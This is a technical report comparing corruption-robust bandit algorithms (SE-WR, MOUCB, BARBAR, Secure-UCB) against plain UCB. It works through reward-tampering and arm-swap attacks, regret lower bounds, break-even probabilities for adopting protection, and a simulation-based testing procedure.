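### Stopping rules for nearly equal arms

The term log(KT/δ)/Δ grows without limit as the gap Δ shrinks, although choosing a nearly optimal arm adds very little regret. To obtain bounds that don't depend on the gaps, Wang and colleagues use a version they call SE-WR-Stop, which stops discarding arms after a certain number of passes and divides the remaining rounds equally among the arms that are left.

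Suppose the designer tolerates gaps up to ε. After about log(KT/δ)/ε² + C/ε pulls of each surviving arm, the learner has discarded the arms with gaps well above ε. Those arms add at most about K·log(KT/δ)/ε + K·C to the regret, and the survivors add about ε·T over the rest of the run. Setting ε = √(K·log(KT/δ)/T) balances the two terms that contain ε.

| SE-WR-Stop stops discarding when N exceeds | Order of the regret bound | Purpose |
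|---|---|---|
| T/K + C·√(T/(K·log(KT/δ))) | √(KT·log(KT/δ)) + K·C | A bound close to the best possible for arbitrary gaps |
| T/K | √(KT·(log(KT/δ) + C)) | A component for algorithms that don't know the budget |

The second rule comes from the same calculation with (log(KT/δ) + C)/ε² pulls. Apart from constants, its bound is never better than the first. Wang and colleagues want this bound because their method for unknown budgets combines several copies of the algorithm, and the theorem they use to combine them requires a bound in which the budget multiplies a power of T.

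Neither bound requires the learner to stop discarding arms. Arms with gaps below ε add at most ε·T to the regret in total, and the usual bound on pull counts limits the regret from the other arms. Plain SE-WR therefore satisfies the first bound. It also satisfies the second, because K·C is at most √(KTC) whenever K·C is at most T, and for larger budgets the second bound exceeds the largest possible regret of a run.

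In practice, stopping can only keep bad arms from being discarded, so Wang and colleagues recommend plain SE-WR. Their experiment ran for 200,000 rounds with ten arms that give a reward of 1 with probabilities from 0.9 down to 0.45 in steps of 0.05. The stopping versions did worst when there was no attack and C = 0. If each arm's average equals its true mean and δ = 0.05, SE-WR-Stop stops discarding arms at 20,000 pulls per survivor, before it has discarded the second-best arm. Plain SE-WR would discard that arm after about 29,000 pulls per survivor. The calculated regret is about 7,300 with stopping and 4,100 without.

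The results for the largest budget, C = 9,000, are harder to explain. Wang and colleagues report that SE-WR's regret grew more slowly than T. But while all ten arms survive, none can get more than 20,000 pulls, so the tampering part of the discard threshold, 2C/N, never falls below 0.9. The true means differ by at most 0.45, and after 20,000 pulls the attacker can add at most another 0.45. Earlier in the run, the threshold is even harder to reach. The published rule should therefore discard nothing, and pulling all ten arms equally makes regret grow in proportion to T, reaching 45,000 by the end of the run. The experiment may have used narrower intervals than the theorem requires, in which case it doesn't test the guarantee.

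### Discarding compared with ranking

Discarding arms is easier to analyse than choosing them by an index. All remaining arms have the same number of pulls, so one inequality determines when a bad arm is discarded. With an index, the pull counts differ between arms and depend on past rewards, so each arm has to be analysed separately.

Pulling the arms equally also means that discarding a bad arm takes more pulls. A learner that instead ranks the arms by μ̂_a + w(N_a), with the same allowance, stops pulling a bad arm when that arm's allowance falls to about Δ, as MOUCB does. Under the discard rule, the leader's interval is as wide as the bad arm's, so the allowance has to fall to Δ/2. That takes twice as many pulls when tampering dominates and four times as many when noise does. The table gives approximate figures for the front page without an attack, assuming that all averages equal the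 true means.

| Budget C, in minutes | Recipe showings, discarding | Recipe showings, ranking | Total regret, discarding | Total regret, ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 300 | 75 | 220 minutes | 56 minutes |
| 28 | 500 | 170 | 420 | 150 |
| 280 | 1,870 | 800 | 1,740 | 760 |
| 2,800 | 13,200 | 6,300 | 12,900 | 6,200 |

A designer can remove part of the difference with two changes. The first is to enter half of a valid budget in SE-WR. The discard rule allows for the full budget twice, once for each of the two arms it compares, but the attacker can use it only once. Since both arms have N pulls, the attacker can change the difference between their averages by at most C/N, not 2C/N, so entering half the budget keeps the guarantee. The second is to reduce the noise term to √(log(2KT/δ)/(2N)), which is large enough for all arms and pull counts with probability 1 − δ. Together, the changes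 reduce the regret for a 28-minute budget from about 420 minutes to 210. Ranking can use only the second change, which reduces its regret from about 150 minutes to 110.

SE-WR does not have to estimate the range of means, R, but only because it deals with altered rewards. A discard rule for swapped arms would need an upper limit on R, as Liu and Lai's MOUCB does. The rule could use MOUCB's estimate, 2M, without a separate forced phase. Because M is at least as large as any observed difference between two averages, the rule couldn't discard an arm before 4A pulls, and the estimate is already reliable after 2A. On the front page, with a budget of A = 120 swaps, every story would get at least 480 showings.

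### When the attack exceeds the budget

Discarding is permanent, so a learner that wrongly discards the best arm never sees another reward from it. A learner that chooses arms by index can sometimes recover from underrating the best arm, depending on which arm's rewards the attacker has falsified.

Suppose the site sets a corruption budget of 28 minutes, but the attacker adds 2.0 minutes to each of the recipe's first 93 readings, 186 minutes in all. The recipe then averages 3.5 minutes, while the harbour story's unaltered average is 2.0. The difference of 1.5 just exceeds the discard threshold, so SE-WR permanently removes the harbour story and loses about 500,000 minutes over a million visits. A learner that uses the same allowance to rank the stories, without discarding any, also shows the recipe next. But the attacker doesn't alter the new readings, so the recipe's average falls, and after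 about 130 more showings the harbour story has the larger index again.

Ranking does no better than discarding if the attacker instead reports zero for the harbour story's readings. After 36 zeros, the story's index is below the recipe's true mean of 1.5. Like MOUCB's noise width, w(N) doesn't grow with time, so ranking never chooses the story again, and the attacker has used only 72 minutes. SE-WR needs 93 zeros to discard the story, because it waits for the two intervals to separate. Ranking can recover from inflated readings for a rival arm, but it takes fewer false readings of the best arm to make ranking abandon it.

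Mistakenly discarding the best arm does less harm per round if it happens late in the run. Wang and colleagues show that if the true total is C and the learner has allowed for only Ĉ, the arm that displaces the best one is worse by at most 2(C − Ĉ)/N, where N is the number of times each surviving arm has been pulled. With a true total of 186 minutes and an allowance of 28, this limit is about 0.03 minutes per visit after 10,000 pulls of each arm. After 93 pulls, it is 3.4 minutes, which is too large to guarantee anything on this site.

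*Better Algorithms for Stochastic Bandits with Adversarial Corruptions* (Gupta, Koren and Talwar, 2019) introduces BARBAR, an algorithm that never permanently discards an arm. BARBAR divides the run into blocks of rapidly increasing length and estimates each arm's gap from the previous block alone. It pulls the arm about 1/gap² times, up to a limit that rises from block to block, so even an arm that looks bad keeps getting a few pulls and old tampering loses its influence. An attacker can still affect how long BARBAR's blocks last, and *A Near-optimal, Scalable and Parallelizable Framework for Stochastic Bandits* (2025) removes that weakness with block lengths that don't depend on the rewards. Both papers assume the corruption model, and BARBAR's random pulls would give it little protection in the attack model.

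## The price of protection in a worked comparison with plain UCB

A regret bound is an upper limit, and the regret in an actual run may be much lower. To decide whether MOUCB is worth using, a designer needs to compare its regret with plain UCB's on the same problem, with and without an attack. Liu and Lai published one such comparison.

### The simulation

Liu and Lai used ten arms with normally distributed rewards and means from 0.1 to 1.0 in steps of 0.1. They averaged the results over 20 trials of ten million rounds each. The attacker wanted the learner to pull the arm with mean 0.6 and could make at most 2,000 swaps. MOUCB had a budget of A = 3,000. Liu and Lai state σ = 0.1 only for their attack experiments, but they describe the MOUCB settings as similar, so σ was probably 0.1 here too.

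Each algorithm ran without an attack, against the swapping attack described at the start of the report, and against an attacker who knows the true means and so always substitutes the worst arm. Without an attack, UCB pulled the best arm in nearly every round. Under either attack, it pulled a worse arm very often, and its regret grew in proportion to T. MOUCB's regret levelled off in all three conditions, and its three regret curves were almost identical. Liu and Lai conclude that MOUCB under attack performs almost as well as UCB without one.

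That is true of how many times each algorithm pulled the best arm, but far from true of regret. Liu and Lai published graphs but no totals, so the totals below come from a calculation with their settings, not from their simulation.

### What each algorithm loses without an attack

For plain UCB there is a precise formula. Han, Khamaru and Zhang (2024), in *UCB algorithms for multi-armed bandits*, ignore the noise and find the pull counts at which every arm has the same index. If the uncertainty allowance after N pulls is σγ/√N, arm a gets

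n_a = n*·(1 + √n*·Δ_a/(σγ))^(−2)

pulls, where n* is the number that makes the counts add up to T. They prove that UCB's actual counts come close to these as the run gets longer. Their version keeps γ fixed, while the allowance in the attack papers grows with the round number, but by the last round it corresponds to γ = 3·√(log T), or about 12. The formula then gives 144 pulls for the second-best arm, about two for the worst, and a total regret of about 41. It is rough for arms with only two or three pulls. The older guarantee of 36σ²·log T/Δ_a per arm adds up to about 160, so UCB's clean regret lies somewhere between 40 and 160, and probably near 40.

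The same approach gives only an estimate for MOUCB, because Han and colleagues' theorem doesn't cover an index that depends on the other arms' averages. MOUCB first pulls every arm 6,000 times, which takes 60,000 rounds, less than one per cent of the run, and adds 27,000 to the regret. It then keeps returning to each bad arm until that arm's index falls to the level of the best arm's. The table assumes that every observed average equals the true mean.

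| Gap of the arm | MOUCB pulls | Lost in forced phase | Lost afterwards | MOUCB total | UCB pulls | UCB total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 60,400 | 600 | 5,440 | 6,040 | 144 | 14 |
| 0.2 | 29,500 | 1,200 | 4,700 | 5,900 | 36 | 7 |
| 0.4 | 14,500 | 2,400 | 3,400 | 5,800 | 9 | 4 |
| 0.9 | 6,350 | 5,400 | 320 | 5,720 | 2 | 2 |
| All nine bad arms | 167,000 | 27,000 | 25,300 | 52,300 | 220 | 41 |

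When nobody attacks, MOUCB's regret is about 1,300 times UCB's. The bound printed in Theorem 3 is loose here, allowing about 68,000.

MOUCB's loss is nearly the same for every bad arm, whatever the gap. Late in the run the estimate M is close to the true range of means R, so the tampering allowance of arm a is about 2A·R/N_a. MOUCB drops the arm when this allowance has shrunk to Δ_a, after about 2A·R/Δ_a pulls. Each pull loses Δ_a, so the gap cancels and the arm costs

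2A·R

which is 5,400 here. The second-best arm loses little per pull but gets ten times as many pulls as the worst, while the worst arm does nearly all its damage in the forced phase. The noise widths raise the cost of each arm slightly, to between 5,700 and 6,000. Plain UCB behaves differently: its loss on an arm is proportional to 1/Δ_a, so arms close to the best cost the most.

The uncertainty about σ hardly matters to the comparison. With σ = 0.3, MOUCB would lose about 60,000 and UCB about 365.

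### Why the published curves look alike

The vertical axis on the graphs of best-arm pulls goes from 0 to 10 million. By the end of the run, MOUCB has pulled the best arm about 9.83 million times and UCB more than 9.99 million. The difference is less than two per cent of the graph's height, so the two curves look like the same diagonal line.

Regret would show the difference, but Liu and Lai plot the two algorithms' regret in separate graphs with very different scales. The axis is marked from 0 to 0.006 for MOUCB and from −0.1 to 0.4 for UCB. These values are too small to be total regret, because MOUCB's forced phase alone loses 27,000. They fit if the graphs show total regret divided by the ten million rounds of the full run. MOUCB's 52,300 then becomes 0.0052, and UCB under attack, which loses 0.4 in nearly every round, ends at 0.4. A running average, which divides by the rounds played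 so far, would not fit, because MOUCB loses 0.45 per round during the forced phase and its curve would start far above the top of the graph. The axis label is only "Pseudo-Regret", so a reader could easily miss the division. On this scale, UCB's regret without an attack is about 0.000004 and looks like zero.

About 97 per cent of MOUCB's loss occurs in the first million rounds, so its curve is nearly flat for the rest of the run. The curve has the logarithmic shape that Liu and Lai report, but it is much higher than UCB's.

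MOUCB's three curves coincide because the algorithm explores as if an attack of 3,000 swaps were under way, whether or not one is. The simulated attacks were also poorly suited to harming it. If the attacker who knows the means starts at once, it uses all 2,000 swaps in about 2,500 rounds, well inside the forced phase, when MOUCB ignores rewards. The swaps are spread evenly over eight arms, so about 250 fall on the best arm, and they lower its average by less than 0.04 by the end of the phase. Most of the others lower the averages of bad arms, so MOUCB pulls those arms slightly less often later. After allowing for the rewards lost in the swaps themselves, the attack adds only about 200 to the total.

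| Calculated total regret | No attack | Attacker who knows the means |
|---|---|---|
| Plain UCB | 41 | 4 million |
| MOUCB, A = 3,000 | 52,300 | 52,500 |

The attacker who has to learn which arm is worst produces nearly the same totals. The experiment supports the claim that MOUCB withstands attacks that defeat UCB, but these attacks were designed for UCB. A fair test of MOUCB would concentrate the swaps on the best arm.

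### Reducing the cost

The designer can halve the regret that protection adds by supplying an upper limit U on the range of means, so that MOUCB needs no forced phase. The calculated total regret is about 26,000 with U = 0.9, the exact value here, and about 29,000 with U = 1, the natural choice for means between 0 and 1.

A tighter budget also lowers regret. Each unit of the budget A adds about 17 to the regret in this problem, so the margin between the attacker's 2,000 swaps and the budget of 3,000 accounts for about 17,000 of the 52,300. With a budget just above 2,000 and a known range, the total would be about 17,500. Replacing β with the narrower martingale width lowers regret by less than 3,000, because the tampering allowance is much larger than the noise width the whole time the algorithm is exploring bad arms.

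Even after these reductions, MOUCB's regret is hundreds of times that of UCB when there is no attack. Whether that is acceptable depends on how likely an attack is.

### When protection pays

Under a successful attack towards the arm with mean 0.6, UCB loses 0.4 in nearly every round, or 4 million in all. The attacker needs only about 50 swaps to cause this loss. The lemma by Zeng and colleagues gives an exponential wait, so if UCB had pulled the best arm six times and the attacker had swapped in the worst arm each time, UCB would not pull the best arm again until about round 17 million, ignoring noise.

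Let p be the probability that a run suffers such an attack. UCB's expected regret is then about p times 4 million, and MOUCB's is about 52,300 with or without the attack. The two are equal when

p = 52,300 / 4,000,000 = 1.3 per cent

MOUCB has lower expected regret than plain UCB if an attack would succeed in more than about one run in 77. This break-even point depends on which arm the attacker promotes, because promoting a worse arm adds more to UCB's regret and hardly affects MOUCB's.

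| Mean of the attacker's target | UCB's loss under attack | Break-even, MOUCB | Break-even, known range of 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1 million | 5.2 per cent | 2.6 per cent |
| 0.6 | 4 million | 1.3 | 0.65 |
| 0.2 | 8 million | 0.65 | 0.32 |

Only attacks that stay within the budget count towards p, because MOUCB may fail against larger ones. The attack must also come early, because once UCB has pulled the best arm five million times, an attacker would need more than four million swaps to bring its average below 0.6. An operator who starts with a trusted period of several million rounds therefore has much less reason to accept the extra regret of protection afterwards.

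The calculation also treats a guaranteed loss of 52,300 as equivalent to a 1.3 per cent chance of losing 4 million. An operator who could not survive the larger loss should accept MOUCB's guaranteed loss even at lower probabilities of attack.

For other budgets and run lengths, the break-even probability is roughly

2A·R·(K − 1) / (T·Δ_target)

where Δ_target is the gap of the arm the attacker promotes. The numerator is MOUCB's cost over all bad arms and the denominator is UCB's loss under attack. In the ten-arm problem, with the target at 0.6, this comes to about 40·A/T. The table includes the noise widths.

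| Budget A | 1 million rounds | 10 million rounds | 100 million rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 swaps | 1.5 per cent | 0.15 per cent | 0.015 per cent |
| 3,000 | 13 | 1.3 | 0.13 |
| 30,000 | 81 | 12 | 1.2 |

MOUCB's extra regret hardly changes as the run gets longer, while the loss it prevents grows in proportion to T. Protection against a fixed budget is therefore easier to justify in a longer run. If the budget has to be a fixed share of the rounds, a longer run doesn't help, and at one swap per thousand rounds the break-even probability stays near 4 per cent.

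If the attack budget is a large enough share of the rounds, MOUCB loses more than plain UCB does under attack. At T/20, the largest budget that Theorem 3 permits here, the forced phase fills the entire run. MOUCB would then pull all ten arms equally and lose 0.45 per round, while UCB under attack loses 0.4.

The three-story front page is a more favourable case for MOUCB because the budget is small compared with the traffic and there are only two bad stories to explore. With A = 120 and a million visitors, MOUCB loses about 850 minutes without an attack and UCB loses about 93. UCB loses about 500,000 minutes under an attack that promotes the recipe, so MOUCB has the lower expected regret if the chance of an attack exceeds about 0.15 per cent.

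### What it takes to break MOUCB

MOUCB's guarantee covers only attacks within the budget, but an attacker who makes 3,001 swaps doesn't necessarily succeed. Suppose the attacker replaces the best arm with the worst every time MOUCB chooses it, and leaves the other arms alone. The best arm's observed average is then 0.1. Its index is still high after the forced phase, because the tampering allowance is (2A/N_a)·M and the observed averages still range from 0.1 to 0.9. MOUCB keeps pulling the arm until that allowance falls to about 0.8, which takes about 6,400 pulls.

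The attacker therefore needs about 6,400 swaps, a little more than 2A, to make MOUCB settle on the second-best arm. To promote the arm with mean 0.6, the attacker must suppress all four better arms, which takes about 26,600 swaps. With plain UCB, suppressing the same four arms would take about 24 swaps. In this problem, MOUCB multiplies the number of swaps the attacker needs by about a thousand, and it increases clean regret by a similar factor.

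These figures apply to one simple attack, and a cleverer one might need fewer swaps. A designer who expects 5,000 swaps should therefore not use these figures to justify setting A to 3,000. They are more useful for judging how bad the consequences of an underestimate could be.

Once this attack succeeds, MOUCB never pulls the suppressed arms again, so total regret jumps as soon as the attacker has made enough swaps.

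| Swaps, all on the best arm's first pulls | MOUCB's calculated total regret |
|---|---|
| 0 | 52,300 |
| 2,999 | 55,000 |
| 6,000 | 62,000 |
| 6,500 | just over 1 million |

This is the "robust-or-not" behaviour that Wang and colleagues describe for budget-based algorithms. Three swaps on plain UCB would have the same effect as 6,500 on MOUCB.

### A test before launch

A designer can check these trade-offs by simulating arms that resemble the real ones. The attacks should suit the algorithm under test by starting early and concentrating on the best arm. Wang and colleagues prove their lower bound with such an attack, in which the attacker hides the rewarding arm, starting with its first pull and continuing until the budget runs out.

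1. Run MOUCB and plain UCB without an attack, giving MOUCB the budget it will have after launch. The difference in total regret is the price of protection.
2. Replace the best arm with the worst from its first pull onwards, and stop just below the budget. MOUCB's regret should rise by about one R per swap and remain below the bound.
3. Repeat the attack with 1.5, 2, 2.5 and 3 times the budget, and record where the regret jumps. Then repeat it against every arm better than a likely target.
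4. Run the attack that defeats plain UCB, to measure the loss that protection would prevent.

The clean run in step 1 must use the same budget as the attacked runs, because turning protection off there would hide how the wider bounds affect regret on clean data. *Corruption-Robust Sparse Linear Contextual Bandits with Knapsack Constraints* ran its protected method on clean data with the budget unchanged. At the highest attack level, relative regret was 1.33 per cent with protection and 2.01 per cent without. The attack added 1.15 percentage points to the protected method's regret and 1.25 to the unprotected method's, so most of the protected method's advantage was present without an attack. The wider bounds reduced regret on clean data in that problem, whereas they increase it substantially in the ten-arm problem.

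That paper used 20 pairs of runs, and within each pair the competing methods faced the same contexts, genuine outcomes and planned attacks. It calculated its error ranges by resampling whole runs, since the rounds within a run are not independent. A designer testing MOUCB can pair runs in much the same way by generating a list of rewards for each arm in advance and giving both algorithms the n-th reward on an arm's list at that arm's n-th genuine pull.

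Twenty runs are enough to estimate the typical regret, but not to check a guarantee with δ = 0.05. If the true failure rate were one in twenty, all 20 runs would still succeed about 36 per cent of the time. It takes 59 runs without a failure to show with 95 per cent confidence that fewer than one run in twenty fails. The designer should report the worst run as well as the average, because the regret from a single abandoned arm can exceed the total from all the other runs.

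The main result should be total regret at the end of the run, in units such as minutes or clicks, with both algorithms on the same graph. A logarithmic vertical axis makes 41, 52,300 and 4 million visible together. If there is room for a second result, the most useful is regret at the end of the forced phase, from which the operator can learn how much the system will lose before it starts to favour any arm.

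## Why robustness must cost regret

In the ten-arm test, MOUCB's clean regret is hundreds of times that of plain UCB even with the best settings. Two theorems show that no algorithm can lose as little as UCB when nobody attacks and still resist an attacker who acts after each choice. One uses the algorithm's clean regret to put an upper limit on the budget an attacker needs to succeed, and the other sets a minimum loss that grows with the attack budget and the number of arms.

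### Low clean regret makes attacks cheap

Suppose an attacker wants to promote the recipe on the three-story front page and reports a reading time of zero whenever the site shows another story. The learner then receives the same data it would get from a site with no attacker where the recipe averages 1.5 minutes and nobody reads the other two stories. On that site, an algorithm with low clean regret soon shows the recipe to nearly every visitor. It must do the same under attack, because it receives the same data.

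The attack also needs few false readings. Let L be the algorithm's clean regret on the imaginary honest site. Each showing of another story loses 1.5 minutes there, so the expected number of such showings is L/1.5. The attacker falsifies at most one reading per showing. UCB would show each of the other two stories about 14 times in a million visits, so about 28 false readings are enough.

Rangi and colleagues prove the general version for rewards between 0 and 1. If the clean regret grows as (log T)^α/Δ^β for each bad arm, where α and β are at least 1, the expected number of false rewards is at most of order

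(K − 1)·(log T)^α / μ^(β+1)

where μ is the target's true mean. The target gets nearly all the pulls, so the true regret grows in proportion to T.

The argument works only if the algorithm performs well on both the real problem and the imaginary one. A site that always shows the harbour story has no regret on this front page, and no attack can change its behaviour, but it would do badly if the recipe were better. The theorem therefore applies to algorithms that can learn which arm is best, whichever it is.

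Several papers have proved versions of this result under different assumptions. Jun and colleagues gave the argument for an attacker who knows the true means. Liu and Shroff (2019), in *Data Poisoning Attacks on Stochastic Bandits*, extended it to an attacker who knows neither the means nor the algorithm and may change a reward by any amount. They describe it as the first result to show that no stochastic bandit algorithm can be both good and robust against attacks during the run. He and colleagues proved a version for linear contextual bandits in 2022. Zuo uses their theorem to state that an attacker whose total change grows more slowly than T can force linear regret on any low-regret algorithm. Wang and colleagues combine these results into the simplest statement, that if an algorithm has regret R_T without an attack, an attack with a total change of order R_T can make its regret linear.

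Rangi and colleagues limit only the expected cost of the attack, whereas a budget limits the cost in every run. This difference matters little here. If the expected cost is E, an attacker who stops once the cost reaches 2E still completes the attack in at least half the runs, by Markov's inequality. Regret is linear in those runs, so average regret is linear too.

Bandit algorithms that assume no fixed means and guarantee low regret on any sequence of rewards are also vulnerable. *Adversarial Attacks on Adversarial Bandits* (2023) presents attacks that mislead every such algorithm into pulling the target in nearly all rounds, again with a total change that grows more slowly than T. The guarantee applies only to the rewards the algorithm receives, which the attacker has changed.

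### What "order log T" can mean in practice

The theorem shows how fast the attack's cost grows, but the constants can be large. Suppose three stories attract 5, 3 and 2 per cent of visitors, and the attacker promotes the worst by deleting every click on the other two. With σ = 1/2, UCB's allowance is large compared with the target's 2 per cent click rate, so it shows each of the other stories about 47,000 times in a million visits before it settles on the target. That number still grows logarithmically, but it is multiplied by 1/μ², where μ is the target's click rate.

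Most of those showings produce no click, so the attacker has nothing to change. The attacker needs about 3,800 deletions, which is 5 per cent of one story's 47,000 results plus 3 per cent of the other's. Rangi and colleagues count every showing as an attack, so for rarely clicked stories their bound is much higher than the number of changes the attacker needs.

Although the theorem shows that algorithms with low clean regret are easy to attack, high clean regret alone doesn't protect an algorithm. A site that showed the horoscope to its first 10,000 visitors and then switched to UCB would lose 10,000 minutes and gain no protection. MOUCB's clean regret is of order A because it checks every arm that an attacker might have misrepresented, and this checking protects it against A swaps. UCB's clean regret is only logarithmic, so it is open to attacks of logarithmic size.

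### Hiding the best arm until the budget runs out

Wang and colleagues prove that an attacker with budget C can force regret of order K·C on any algorithm. They credit Bogunovic and colleagues with the original result, which was for linear bandits.

The proof uses K possible problems. In problem k, arm k always gives a reward of ε and every other arm always gives 0. Whenever the learner pulls arm k, the attacker changes the reward to 0. Each change uses ε of the attacker's budget C, so the attacker can do this for n = ⌊C/ε⌋ pulls (C/ε rounded down). Until the budget runs out, the learner receives only zeros and can't distinguish the K problems.

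After n·⌊K/2⌋ rounds, at least half the arms have been pulled at most n times. If the arm with a positive mean reward is one of them, the learner has seen only zeros and has spent at least n·(⌊K/2⌋ − 1) rounds on the other arms. Each of those rounds adds ε to the regret, so the regret is about C·(K/2 − 1).

With two or three arms this expression is zero, so the published proof gives no information about the front page. A small change fixes that. Suppose the learner follows a fixed rule, and let the paying arm be the last to reach n + 1 pulls. By then the learner has pulled each of the other K − 1 arms at least n + 1 times, and since (n + 1)·ε is greater than C, the regret is more than

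(K − 1)·C

If some arm never reaches n + 1 pulls, the learner never discovers that it gives a reward, and in a run of at least K·(n + 1) rounds the loss is at least as large. A learner that picks arms at random can't be sure of avoiding this loss, but it can halve it in expectation, because on average the rewarding arm comes in the middle of the order.

Suppose one story on the front page holds readers for 2.0 minutes, nobody reads the other two, and the attacker can remove 28 minutes in total. The attacker can hide 14 readings of the good story, so the site may show each worthless story 15 times before it sees a genuine reading of the good one. That loses 60 minutes. With 30 stories, only one of them good, the loss is 870 minutes for the same attacker budget.

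The size of ε cancels out of the result. A smaller advantage takes less bias to hide in each round, so the attacker can hide it for longer, but the learner also loses less per round. For the same reason, MOUCB loses about the same amount on every bad arm in the ten-arm test.

### Widened bounds come close to the minimum

SE-WR's regret bound has a tampering term of order K·C, which matches the theorem apart from constants. The ranking rule described with SE-WR pulls the arm with the largest μ̂_a + w(N_a). A short calculation for this rule gives a bound much closer to the theorem's, at least when noise is negligible.

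Let c_a be the amount the attacker spends on raising arm a's rewards. The best arm's index never falls below its true mean, because its allowance covers the whole budget. The learner therefore pulls arm a only while

Δ_a ≤ (C + c_a)/N_a

which limits the regret from that arm to C + c_a, apart from one last pull. The attacker can spend the budget only once, so the amounts c_a add up to at most C. The total regret is then at most

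(K − 1)·C + C = K·C

while no fixed rule can guarantee less than (K − 1)·C. Without noise, this leaves very little room for a better algorithm when the learner knows the budget. Neither theorem gives such precise constants when noise and tampering act together.

### The minimum loss when nobody attacks

The hidden-arm problem measures regret during an attack. Most operators will rarely be attacked, so they also need to know how much regret a robust algorithm must incur on clean data.

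Suppose arm a has gap Δ_a in a clean problem but is the best arm by a small margin x in a second problem. An attacker can make the second problem look identical to the first by subtracting Δ_a + x from each of arm a's rewards, and a budget of C covers C/(Δ_a + x) pulls. If the learner pulls arm a no more often than that in the clean problem, it does the same in the second and loses x in nearly every round.

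A learner that promises to keep regret below some limit against every attack within the budget can't allow this once x·T exceeds the limit. In the clean problem, it must therefore pull arm a more than C/(Δ_a + x) times in nearly every run, although nobody is attacking. Each pull loses Δ_a, so the arm costs at least

C·Δ_a/(Δ_a + x)

In a long run x can be very small, and the added regret is close to C for every bad arm. The table compares this minimum with the ranking rule on the front page, for a million visitors.

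| Budget C, in minutes | Minimum clean regret | Ranking rule, no attack |
|---|---|---|
| 28 | 56 minutes | 150 minutes |
| 280 | 560 | 760 |
| 2,800 | 5,500 | 6,200 |

The minimum does not include the effect of noise. This omission explains much of the difference between the minimum and the ranking rule's regret at the smallest budget. At the largest budget, the ranking rule's regret is only about an eighth higher than the minimum for any equally robust algorithm.

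This argument also fills a gap in a second result by Wang and colleagues, which combines the usual loss from noise with the loss from tampering into a single lower bound of roughly

Σ_a log T/Δ_a + K·C

Their proof adds a bound for ordinary noisy problems to a bound for special noiseless ones, but the two need not apply to the same problem. Comparing each clean problem with a disguised one shows that the tampering term also appears in ordinary problems, provided some arm could be slightly better than the current best.

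### Swapped arms

Both theorems concern altered rewards. Wang and colleagues don't extend them to the swaps that MOUCB defends against, but the arguments also apply to swaps with small changes.

For the first theorem, the target can be any arm except the worst, and the attacker replaces every non-target arm the learner picks with the worst arm. The rewards then match those of a clean problem in which all the other arms are equally bad, so the learner's low clean regret leads it to the target. The number of swaps is at most the learner's regret on that clean problem divided by the target's lead over the worst arm.

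For the second, the attacker replaces the paying arm with a worthless one. With A swaps it can hide the arm for A pulls, whatever ε is. The learner wastes more than A pulls on each of the other K − 1 arms, and the swapped pulls also earn nothing, so the regret is at least

K·A·R

where R is the range of means, here equal to ε. With no noise, MOUCB's corrected bound on this problem is about six times as large. Its growth with K, A and R is therefore the best possible, but the constant may not be.

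The minimum clean regret is harder to determine. A swap can't subtract an exact amount, so the attacker has to disguise a good arm by mixing its rewards with those of the worst arm. If rewards are clicks, the disguise is perfect, because a mixture of two click rates looks like a single rate in between. If rewards are reading times, the mixture may form two clusters, which a learner that examined the whole distribution might detect. For learners that use only averages, such as MOUCB, the minimum is about A·R for each bad arm except the worst. The worst arm is an exception because no real arm produces rewards low enough to disguise a good arm as the worst one.

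In Liu and Lai's ten-arm test, this limit comes to about 21,000 over the whole run. The calculated clean regret was 52,300 for MOUCB and about 26,000 for the version that knows the range of means, so a designer who can supply that range can get close to the limit. Neither theorem shows whether a learner that has to estimate the range must incur twice as much regret.

### When the attacker must commit first

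The lower bound of K·C depends on an attacker who sees each choice. In the corruption model, the attacker doesn't see the choice and has to hide the best arm in every round. This uses ε of the budget each time, so a total budget of C′ lasts for only C′/ε rounds. The learner loses at most ε in each of these rounds, so the total loss from hiding the arm is about C′, however many arms there are.

Wang and colleagues conclude that, for a known budget, the unavoidable extra regret is of order K·C in the attack model and C′ in the corruption model. On the site with 30 stories, an attacker with 28 minutes who acts after seeing each choice can cause a loss of 870 minutes. If the attacker must instead commit before each choice, and the learner chooses at random, the attacker can hide the good story from only 14 visitors and cause a loss of about 27 minutes.

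MOUCB and SE-WR don't benefit from this difference against an attacker who can predict their pulls.

A bound for the corruption model can appear lower than C′ if it measures regret in the corrupted rewards, while the lower bound uses the true ones. Wang and colleagues cite one such bound, for an algorithm by Zimmert and Seldin, with a tampering term of only √(C′·log T). The two measures can differ by twice the total tampering, so converting the result to true rewards brings back a term of order C′.

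### Verified rewards and weaker goals

Both theorems assume that the attacker can alter every reward the learner sees. Secure-UCB, proposed by Rangi and colleagues, can check some rewards through a secure channel, and its regret stays of order log T however much the attacker changes. They prove that order log T checks are enough for this guarantee, and that no algorithm can achieve it with a lower order of checks. In their two-arm simulation, an attacker who set every reward from the better arm to zero caused linear regret for UCB and BARBAR, but not for Secure-UCB.

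The constants are again large. Secure-UCB verifies every reward from an arm until it has verified about 1,200·log T/Δ² of them, where Δ is the smallest gap. In that simulation the gap was 0.2, so over a million rounds the algorithm would verify at least the first 414,000 rewards from the better arm.

Zuo instead aims for a high competitive ratio, which is the share of the best possible reward that the learner collects. His two algorithms bring this ratio as close to 1 as the designer likes, provided that the total tampering grows more slowly than T. This doesn't contradict the theorems, because missing even a small fixed share of the reward is a loss proportional to T. On the front page, collecting 99 per cent of the possible reading time would mean losing 20,000 minutes over a million visitors, while MOUCB with a budget of 120 swaps loses about 850 when nobody attacks.

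## What to do when the attack budget is unknown

MOUCB and SE-WR, the method that discards arms by widened confidence intervals, both need an attack budget before the first round. Several other algorithms don't. Not knowing the budget adds little to their guaranteed regret if the attacker commits to an attack before each arm is chosen, but a great deal if the attacker sees the chosen arm first.

### Why clean regret can't stay logarithmic

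An algorithm that knows the attack budget can explore more when the budget is large and less when it is small. An algorithm without this information behaves the same way on clean data whatever the budget is, so it has a single clean regret, R_T. The trade-off theorem in the previous section shows that an attack with a total change of order R_T can make this algorithm's regret proportional to T. Its clean regret must therefore be at least of the order of the largest attack it is meant to withstand.

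Wang and colleagues use this to rule out any guarantee that bounds regret by a power of log T plus a power of C for every C. If regret without an attack were of order (log T)², an attack of the same order would make regret linear in T, but the guarantee would limit it to a power of log T.

The same reasoning limits guarantees of the form T^α + C^β, with α between 1/2 and 1. An attack of order T^α makes regret linear, so C^β, which is then T^(αβ), must be at least of order T. That requires

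β ≥ 1/α

With α = 1/2, the usual rate for bounds that don't depend on the gaps, the attack term must grow at least as fast as C². Guarantees of the form T^α·C^β must instead satisfy β ≥ 1/α − 1, so the best possible ones are C·√T for α = 1/2 and √C·T^(2/3) for α = 2/3.

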